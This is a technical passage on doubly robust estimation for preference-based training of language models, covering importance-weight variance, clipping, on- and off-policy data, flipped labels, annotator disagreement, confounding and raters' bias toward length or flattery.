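A small per-token divergence of 0.02 arises, for instance, when the behaviour policy picks a token half the time and the target policy picks it 57% of the time. Over 200 tokens, however, the second moment is $1.02^{200} \approx 52$. If the estimator reweights one response in each pair, 10,000 pairs then carry about as much information as 190 fresh comparisons, or fewer than four if the responses are 400 tokens long. DRPO counts each pair in both orders, which roughly doubles the 190 to 390.

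Training makes the problem worse. If the starting model generated the data, all the weights equal 1 at first, and they spread out as the policy improves.

| Divergence per token | Target policy's probability for a token the behaviour policy picks half the time | Second moment over 200 tokens | Fresh comparisons equivalent to 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 52% | 1.4 | 7,300 |
| 0.01 | 55% | 7.3 | 1,400 |
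| 0.02 | 57% | 52 | 190 |
| 0.04 | 60% | 2,600 | 4 |

Trained policies go well beyond the last row. The second moment is at least $e$ raised to the KL divergence of the target policy from the behaviour policy. Song and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO on TL;DR summaries, limited to 53 tokens, and measured a KL divergence of 44.9 from the reference. If the reference policy had generated the comparisons, the second moment would be at least $10^{19}$. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's response distributions at the first and second turns of conversations about competition mathematics. The log ratio averaged only 0.13 per token but 142 per response, a factor of about $10^{62}$. The paper concludes that weighting whole responses is infeasible in that setting.

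### What clipping leaves of the estimator

The usual remedy is to cap the weights. To see what this does, write $\tilde w$ for the capped weight and $\Delta$ for the error of the reward model. The remaining bias in the estimated value of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\tilde w}{w}\Big)\Delta\Big].$$

This is the formula for a wrong behaviour policy, with $\tilde w/w$ in place of $\mu/\hat\mu$. A capped weight therefore acts like an error in the behaviour policy, even when the developer knows that policy exactly. The same formula holds for total preference if the preference model is complementary.

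The next table uses 10,000 scored responses of 200 tokens each, with a divergence of 0.02 per token, and assumes that the log weights are normally distributed. Users accept 50% of all responses, but the reward model predicts 40%, so the uncorrected estimate would be 10 percentage points too low.

| Cap on the weights | Bias left (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7 |
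| 100 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

A cap of 100 gives the smallest total error of the four. With a cap of 2.5, the upper limit DRPO uses in training, more than half of the reward model's error remains. This remaining error is easy to miss because the standard error is small, and a confidence interval based on that standard error would almost never contain the true value.

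Capping the weights also breaks double robustness. The estimate still converges to the truth if the reward or preference model is right, but if that model is wrong, knowing the behaviour policy no longer guarantees convergence. Xu and colleagues observe that setting the weights to zero turns their estimator into the direct method, and capping moves it partway toward that method. A developer can restore double robustness in large samples by raising the cap as the data grow, but this increases the variance again.

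Another option is self-normalisation, which divides the weights by their average. This keeps the correction within the range of the observed residuals. Correct weights average 1 in large samples, so the estimator stays doubly robust there, although it is no longer exactly unbiased. But if one response has nearly all the weight, the correction is still roughly that response's residual.

With self-normalised capped weights, the correction estimates the reward model's average error on responses from a policy other than the target. Shen and colleagues show that any function $\phi(w)$ of the weights implies a policy with probabilities proportional to $\mu\,\phi(w)$. The correction removes the whole bias if the error is the same everywhere, as in the table. Otherwise some bias probably remains, because the reward model is likely to be worst on the responses that only the target policy favours,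 which are the rarest in the data.

### Weights for tokens instead of responses

Reinforcement learning for language models has the same difficulty, because developers update the policy several times on each batch of responses, so the later updates use responses sampled from an older version. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard solution, which is to weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the other tokens' ratios. If every token in a 200-token response is 1% likelier under the target policy, the correct weight for the response is 7.3, but this method weights each token by only 1.01. The approximation is good only when the product of all the ratios is close to 1.

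*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that token-level weights misapply importance sampling, because the reward belongs to the whole response. It reports that using these weights to train large models on long responses can cause a collapse that is often irreversible. Its method, GSPO, weights each response by the geometric mean of its token ratios. If every token is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the behaviour policy, a 10-token response and a 1,000-token response both get a weight of 1.01, though the correct weights are about 1.1 and 21,000. *ReSPO* (2026) shows that this pulls the implied policy towards the behaviour policy as responses get longer. At 200 tokens, the implied policy is proportional to $\mu^{0.995}\pi^{0.005}$, so almost none of the correction remains.

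Weights close to 1 for both responses would defeat the purpose of a doubly robust estimator, because DRPO's correction would nearly vanish, as it does when both weights hit the cap.

VESPO, the method of Shen and colleagues, smoothly reshapes the importance weight $w$ of the whole response. For a response with above-average reward, it uses $w^2 e^{3(1-w)}$, which equals 1 at $w = 1$, 0.2 at $w = 2$ and 0.002 at $w = 4$. VESPO therefore almost ignores the responses to which importance sampling would give the most weight. This keeps training stable, but it does not correct for the data having come from another policy.

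VESPO seems to stabilise training. Shen and colleagues report stable training with up to 64 updates per batch of responses. They trained three models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, making eight updates per batch. On a 30-billion-parameter model that activates only part of its network for each token, VESPO averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it only tied with the best alternative, at 60.9%.

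These methods use very little of the doubly robust idea. GRPO and VESPO subtract the average reward for the prompt from each response's reward, which amounts to using a reward model that predicts the same reward for every response to a prompt. With exact weights, subtracting a fixed baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Shen and colleagues note that this no longer holds once the weights are reshaped.

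The VRPO method of Ye and colleagues avoids large weights by sampling its fresh pairs from the behaviour policy, so it learns little about text the data rarely contain.

Some doubly robust methods outside language modelling avoid multiplying ratios over a long sequence. Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes*, study decisions such as adjusting a patient's dose over time. Their learner compares how often the two policies reach each state, whatever path led there. This helps when many paths lead to the same state. In text generation, the state includes every token so far, so only one path leads to each state and the ratio is still the product of the per-token ratios.

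### Keeping the policy near the data

A KL penalty limits the growth of the weights by keeping the policy close to its reference. It changes the objective but not the estimate of total preference, so it doesn't affect double robustness. However, it also makes the improvement smaller. Suppose the reference policy generated the data, and the rewards of its responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. People would then choose the better of two typical responses only about 56% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the average reward by 0.4, and the weights have a second moment of 55. Doubling $\beta$ lowers the second moment to 2.7 but halves the gain in reward.

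The penalty also controls only an average. Song and colleagues stress that a bounded KL divergence still allows enormous ratios between the policy's probabilities and the reference's. For example, if a policy gave 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces about once in 12 billion attempts, the KL divergence would be only 2.

DPO's penalty acts only through the recorded responses, so Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses that need no labels. On TL;DR, HyPO lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised its win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The policies stay closer to the reference, but a divergence of 27.1 still implies that the importance weights have a second moment of at least 500 billion, which would make importance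 weighting impractical.

Pessimism is a more direct safeguard, in which the developer scores each policy by the lower end of its confidence interval. Suppose a policy near the data has an estimated total preference of 54% with a standard error of 1 point, and a distant policy has 60% with a standard error of 5 points. If the intervals extend two standard errors below the estimates, their lower ends are 52% and 50%, so the developer picks the first policy. The estimates are still doubly robust, but the developer may reject a real improvement. The method also needs accurate standard errors, which tend to be too small when the sample happens to miss the responses with the largest weights.

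In theory, pessimism requires the data to cover only the best policy, not every policy the search might try. Song and colleagues credit this result to Zhan and colleagues, but note that the Zhan algorithm is computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

### Datasets with several sources

The responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 60,000 prompts, come from a pool of models. A developer who can compute every source's probabilities can weight such responses against the whole mixture. If a share $\alpha$ of the responses comes from the target policy, the mixture's probability for any response is at least $\alpha\,\pi(y\mid x)$, so no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$, however long the response. With a 10% share, the weights' second moment is at most 10. In the worst case the responses from other sources add nothing, but they can't overwhelm the estimate with noise.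 The cap applies only to the policy that generated the $\alpha$ share, so it weakens as training moves the model away from that policy.

The responses in a pair may also be far from independent draws. For their on-policy data, Li and Khashabi sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and use the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. With four candidates, a response of median quality appears half as often as it would in random pairs, and one at either extreme appears twice as often. Two responses 10 percentiles apart in quality are paired only 6% as often as they would be at random.

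This selection doesn't affect a preference model that is correct for every pair, because the model predicts the choice given the pair, but it does affect the doubly robust correction, which assumes independent draws. Weighting each response separately can't fix this, because the developer needs the probability of the pair. A pair 10 percentiles apart needs an extra weight of about 17, and one that is 1 percentile apart needs about 1,700. With continuous scores and three or more candidates, the weights that restore random pairs have infinite variance.

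Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, requires that the probability of drawing two responses independently from the reference policy, divided by the probability of that pair in the data, be bounded. This condition holds automatically if the reference policy generated both responses independently. Pairing the best and worst candidates violates it, even if every candidate came from the reference policy.

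If developers keep all the candidate responses, they don't have to reconstruct how somebody picked a pair to compare. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses whole lists of responses that people have ranked to estimate how well another policy would agree with people, without a new human study. However, ranking a list takes more effort than comparing two responses.

### Training on fresh responses

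Sampling new responses from the current policy and labelling them makes every importance weight equal to 1. This approach requires a judge throughout training, and a biased judge can distort the policy's updates in every round.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the advantage of fresh data for linear policies and Bradley-Terry preferences. Its coverage measure $C$ compares how much the response features vary under the best policy and under the policy that generated the data. In the worst case, any method that uses only old data needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. When DPO uses fresh data in each round, poor coverage matters mainly at the start. The first batch has to be large enough to overcome it, but each update then produces a policy that generates more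 informative comparisons. Ignoring constants, with $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, old data would require about 100,000 comparisons and fresh data about 5,000.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. On-policy training had reached only 39.8% after one round. The on-policy runs also received new labels in every round, which may explain part of their advantage.

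Other experiments show that training on a model's own responses can be worse than training on responses from another policy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models on either UltraFeedback responses or the models' own responses. The same preference model supplied all the labels. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

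| Model | Before training | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round of off-policy training | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The Phi-2 differences are within sampling error, but the reversal for Zephyr is large. Sun, Li and colleagues propose that a model needs diverse responses first and high-quality ones later. Coverage offers a similar explanation. A weak model seldom writes a good answer, so comparing its own answers reveals little about good ones. Its answers become more informative once it has learned from stronger models.

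*InCo-DPO* (2025) found the same pattern with pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. These pairs worked better than on-policy pairs for a Mistral model with little post-training, but worse for two models that had already had extensive instruction tuning.

The best source of responses may also depend on the task. Li and Khashabi changed only that source, holding the algorithm and the number of pairs fixed. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, on-policy data raised win rates relative to off-policy data by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lowered them by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations. Each category has few prompts, so these differences are uncertain.

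An equal mixture of off-policy and on-policy data did best overall. On UltraFeedback, the mixture scored 29.4% for the Llama model, compared with 27.9% for off-policy data and 27.3% for on-policy data. For a Tulu 3 model, it scored 20.6%, compared with 14.2% for off-policy data and 15.2% for on-policy data. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points, but this matches the Tulu results alone. The average across both models and both datasets is about 4.5 points.

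These experiments all used DPO without importance weights, so they compare data sources but don't test any correction for the source. A mixture also takes fewer resources than fully online training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of responses from the current model before training starts and adding it to existing datasets. This avoids calling a judge throughout training. If the developer records each response's probability when generating the batch, the batch can later be used for a doubly robust estimate.

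## Which errors remain uncorrected?

A developer who reuses a public dataset usually has to estimate both the preference model and the behaviour policy, and will get both at least slightly wrong. Double robustness gives no guarantee in that case. Other errors can remain even if both models are correct, because the policy class may not contain the best policy and the labels may not measure what the developer cares about.

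### When both first-stage models are wrong

In the example with single rewards, the reward model's value for B is 0.6 instead of 0.9, so the plug-in estimate is 0.58 when the true value is 0.82. Suppose the developer also takes the behaviour policy's probability of B to be 0.05 instead of 0.2. The weight on B is then 16 instead of 4, and the correction is $0.2 \times 16 \times 0.3 = 0.96$. The doubly robust estimate is 1.54, which is impossible because an acceptance rate can't exceed 1. Its error is 0.72, three times the plug-in estimate's error.

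Overestimating B by the same factor only makes the correction too small. If the developer puts B at 0.8, four times too high, the weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.64, which is still slightly better than 0.58.

In the first case the weights average 3.4 instead of 1, a clear warning. Dividing them by that average lowers the estimate to 0.87. With real data the damage can be harder to see, as Kang and Schafer (2007) showed in *Demystifying Double Robustness*. They simulated a population with a mean outcome of 210 and hid half the outcomes so that the visible ones averaged 200. The analyst had to estimate the population mean using distorted versions of the four true covariates. Both the outcome model and the propensity model were therefore wrong, but each model's linear predictor had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct one, and the usual checks showed little sign of a problem.

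The table gives errors over 1,000 simulated samples with both models wrong.

| Estimator | Root mean squared error, n = 200 | Same, n = 1,000 | Median error, n = 200 | Same, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone | 3.26 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| Weighting alone | 8.35 | 12.10 | 3.32 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, one-step | 12.96 | 157.21 | 3.54 | 5.32 |
| Doubly robust, weighted regression | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.74 | 2.98 |
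| Doubly robust, propensity groups as covariates | 3.51 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 1.56 |

A few extreme samples produced the figure of 157, so the median is a fairer measure. But the one-step estimator's median error also grew with the sample size. When at least one model was right, the same estimator had a root mean squared error below 1.8 at the larger sample size, so double robustness held. When both models were wrong, none of the doubly robust methods tested beat plain regression.

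In *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) repeated the simulation and traced the worst estimate, −2,213, to a single record. Its correct weight was 39, but the fitted model gave it 17,068, about 440 times too large. An overestimate of 2% per token, compounded over a 300-token response, would inflate the response's weight by roughly as much. They also argued that luck or cherry-picking had favoured regression. When they swapped the hidden and visible outcomes, regression had a typical error of 5.2 at the larger sample size, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for the doubly robust estimators.

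Kang and Schafer's *Rejoinder* (2007) denies the charge of cherry-picking and explains that regression did well because its errors happened to cancel among the hidden outcomes. Kang and Schafer had expected to show the benefits of using two models. They objected to Bang and Robins's earlier recommendation to use doubly robust methods routinely, but did not reject the methods in general.

Two suggestions from the exchange also apply to preference data. In *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) proposed a hybrid that uses only the outcome model wherever the estimated propensity is very small. With a threshold of 0.1, the developer in the example would keep the estimate of 0.58. Robins and colleagues suggested trying several versions of each model, because a correct propensity model should give the same answer with any outcome model, apart from sampling error. Reward values for B of 0.6 and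 0.7 both lead to 0.82 under the correct behaviour policy, but to 1.54 and 1.30 under the wrong one, which reveals the mistake.

Even a correct propensity model may not help much when the weights are extreme. In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) simulated a treatment with a true effect of 1 on 500 people, with little overlap between the treated and untreated groups. The doubly robust estimate had a root mean squared error of 2.11 with a correct propensity model and a wrong outcome model. With both models wrong, the error was 1.07, about the same as using the wrong outcome model alone (1.09). Excluding people with extreme propensities cut the error to 0.19 when the propensity model was correct, but only to 0.86 when both models were wrong.

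Exclusion did no harm there because the treatment had the same effect on everyone. For a language model, it would mean evaluating the policy only on responses that the old model also tended to write, which leaves out much of what changed. If both models are wrong, improving either one can fix the error, but collecting more comparisons doesn't. Where overlap is poor, Yang and colleagues' results suggest working on the outcome model first, in this case the preference model.

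### When the policy class lacks the best policy

In the three-response counterexample of Gopalan and colleagues, DPO lowers the expected reward even though the labels and the behaviour policy contain no error. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and the mix of pairs in the data determines whether DPO raises or lowers it. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, instead of the first and third, DPO would raise the expected reward.

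Their repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward that the policy implies for each response. Without a restriction, these numbers could explain all the choices and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

To first order, two-stage training with a reward equal to $\delta$ would not move the policy away from the reference. The numbers can absorb only the part of the reward that couldn't have changed the policy anyway.

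In the counterexample, the policy can only shift probability between the first and second responses, so the condition forces these two to have the same $\delta$. The policy must then account for the whole reward gap between them. With $\beta = 10$, it contributes rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and $\delta$ contributes 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which add up to the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The expected reward rises from 1 to about 1.02, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.97. The mix of pairs no longer matters, provided the data contain enough comparisons to determine all the reward gaps.

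The proof applies when $\beta$ is large, so that the policy stays close to the reference. The practical version has one $\delta$ for each recorded response and replaces the theory's condition with a penalty on the same average, computed from the data. A large network has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients in that average are usually linearly independent, and only $\delta = 0$ would satisfy the condition exactly. A very strong penalty would therefore bring back ordinary DPO, and a very weak one would let $\delta$ fit the labels by itself, so the results must depend on a penalty strength in between.

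Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The best of the other methods, DPOP, reached 32.6%. Training on questions from the benchmark narrowed AuxDPO's lead over DPO to about 5 points. In a second set of tests, which checked whether three models gave the better response a higher score, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one. These large gains don't show that AuxDPO works by correcting misspecification. The extra number it adds for each response can also compensate for mislabelled pairs, which would help even if the policy class were not misspecified.

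Neither more data of the same kind nor a better model of the behaviour policy fixes this problem in DPO. Methods that score policies directly, such as DRPO, are less exposed to it. With accurate estimates, they find the best policy in the class for their objective, even if a better one exists outside the class.

### Flipped labels

Annotators sometimes press the wrong button or misread an answer, and doubly robust estimation doesn't correct the resulting label errors. In the earlier example, the true total preference is 0.65. If 20% of labels flip at random, the doubly robust estimate converges to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.59$, even with an exact behaviour policy and a preference model that fits the recorded labels perfectly. More comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around 0.59. Random flips pull every policy's total preference towards one half by the same proportion, so they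 don't change which policy scores highest. But with a fixed KL penalty, training will move the policy less than it should.

A developer who knows the flip rate $\epsilon$ can undo the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss used by robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss with the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. At a flip rate of 20%, this is the same as training towards a label of 1.33 for the chosen response, which can destabilise training in the same way as corrections for AI judges. The noise also grows. For two evenly matched responses, estimating the choice probability takes 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. At 50% the denominator is zero, because the labels are then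 pure noise.

In real data, the chance of a labeling error probably varies from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces FA-DPO, which learns a model of how likely each label is to be wrong. In its experiments with artificial flips, DPO's performance deteriorated quickly as flips became more common, rDPO was moderately robust, and FA-DPO performed consistently. The flip model recovered the pattern of the artificial errors, but labels alone may not reveal such a pattern in real data. If annotators choose the longer of two answers 74% of the time, they may prefer it 74% of the time, or they may prefer it 90% of the time and make mistakes in a fifth of cases.

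Finding the individual bad labels is harder still. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that identifying every flipped label from one label per pair requires reward differences of order $\log n$. For $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons, ignoring constants, this is about 9, and at that difference people choose the better response 99.99% of the time. Most pairs worth labeling are much closer. Their method gives less weight to comparisons that look mislabeled, and its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It also beat DPO trained on clean labels, so some of the gain must come from something other than correcting for bad labels.

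Labels may also be flipped deliberately, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses this case. An attacker can choose which labels to flip, so the overall flip rate is a poor guide to the damage. For ordinary mistakes, a developer gains more from adding some pairs with an obvious right answer than from collecting more single labels, because the developer can use those pairs to measure the error rate directly.

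### Annotators who disagree

Suppose 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake. A majority prefers A to each alternative. But if the comparison response is equally likely to be any of the three, B is preferred most often, at 63% against 57% for A. If the comparison response is never C and is equally likely to be A or B, A leads B by 55% to 45%. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over such users amounts to ranking the responses by their Borda scores.

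B is arguably the better compromise because it is everyone's first or second choice. But the opponent's behavior determined the result, and would do so even if the estimate were perfectly accurate. A preference model that is told which user it is predicting for can learn both rankings, which helps if the assistant can answer the two groups differently. If it must give everyone the same answer, the developer still has to choose how to weigh the groups.

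Disagreement can also make group choices intransitive, even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function fits these preferences, so more data won't fix a Bradley-Terry model. A general preference model fits them exactly, and total preference remains well defined, but the best policy still depends on the opponent. The best response to a model that always answers C is B. Training against B then produces A, and training against A leads back to C. An equal mixture of the three responses ties with every opponent, which avoids the cycle.

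### Confounding by users' own aims

In many datasets, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar) points out that the user's aims can then influence both the prompt and the judgments. It gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers.

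Suppose experts ask 90% of the questions about drug doses and choose the technical answer 80% of the time, while lay users choose it 30% of the time. The overall preference for technical answers in the data is then 75%. If half of these questions to the finished assistant come from lay users, the correct figure is 55%. Importance weights on responses don't fix this error, because the mismatch is in who asks the questions. A preference model that includes the type of user would recover the 80% and 30% rates, which the developer could then reweight. If lay users never asked such questions in the data, collecting more of the same data would not reveal their preferences.

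Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a version of the HH dialogues in which every pair had synthetic labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave each reward model the judge's aim and varied how often that aim matched the type of prompt. When the aim always matched, all three models were less than 55% accurate on mismatched cases, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as they mixed aims and prompts more. A model with a separate output for each aim did better than one that took the aim as an input. Adding an adversary to reduce how much the model's internal representation encoded the aim helped further, especially under strong confounding.

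These models had information that developers rarely have, since users don't usually state their aims. Asking people to judge randomly assigned prompts that others wrote would remove this source of confounding, but it would be somewhat less realistic.

### Raters who reward length or flattery

Two different problems can produce a reward model that favours long answers. In one, raters care about quality, but long answers in the data also tend to be better, so the model can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this problem with two other features, truthfulness and instruction following. When the two were uncorrelated in training, the reward model was 64.5% accurate on test pairs in which they were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy on those test pairs fell to 57.8%, although it stayed near 68% on pairs like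 those in training. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63. More data would eventually help, because some pairs still separate the features, but collecting more of those pairs in particular would help sooner.

Doubly robust estimation does not correct the raters' own bias toward length or flattery. If flattery adds 0.5 to a response's apparent reward, raters choose the flattering version of an otherwise identical answer 62% of the time. A policy that learned only to flatter would then have a total preference of 62%, and a doubly robust estimator would estimate that figure accurately. Neither more labels from these raters nor a better preference model would lower it. Human labels can correct an AI judge's bias toward flattery only if people don't share it. The developer needs a different measurement, such as checking facts or asking users later whether the advice worked.

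### What "robust" protects against

Several methods with "robust" in their names address different errors:

| Kind of robustness | What can be wrong | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|
| Double robustness | either of two first-stage models | add weighted residuals to predictions |
| Robustness to label noise | a share of the recorded choices | adjust the loss for flips, or downweight suspicious pairs |
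| Robustness to distribution shift | the mix of prompts, users or responses | train for the worst case among similar mixes |
| Robustness to reward hacking | the reward of responses that training seeks out | penalise or distrust unfamiliar responses |

Doubly robust estimation doesn't by itself correct for a difference between the prompts in the data and those that real users send. If a policy wins 70% of comparisons on code and 40% on chat, a doubly robust estimate from an even mix of prompts will be 55%. If only a tenth of real users ask about code, the win rate in use will be 43%. Reward hacking is a separate problem because the responses that the preference model overrates are often rare in the data, so there is little data for correcting those errors.

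A commenter on the statistics blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) wasn't sure what to do with double robustness because both assumptions are false in practice. Defenders can reply that the correction often helps anyway. For any one response, it shrinks the reward model's error as long as the estimated behaviour probability is more than half the true one. Even Kang and Schafer agreed that these estimators work well in many situations. Xu and colleagues found much smaller errors on film reviews when either model was right, and a developer who recorded the behaviour probabilities already has one right model. Flipped labels and flattery also affect an uncorrected estimate, so they don't justify leaving in an avoidable error.

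This defence is convincing when the behaviour probabilities are known and the weights are moderate. It is much weaker for long responses with estimated probabilities, because underestimating each token's probability by an average of about 0.35% halves the estimated probability of a 200-token response. Correcting one error can also expose another that it was offsetting. If a poor reward model lowers a policy's estimated win rate by 6 points and the raters' taste for flattery raises it by 5, the uncorrected estimate is 1 point too low, but perfectly correcting for the reward model leaves it 5 points too high.
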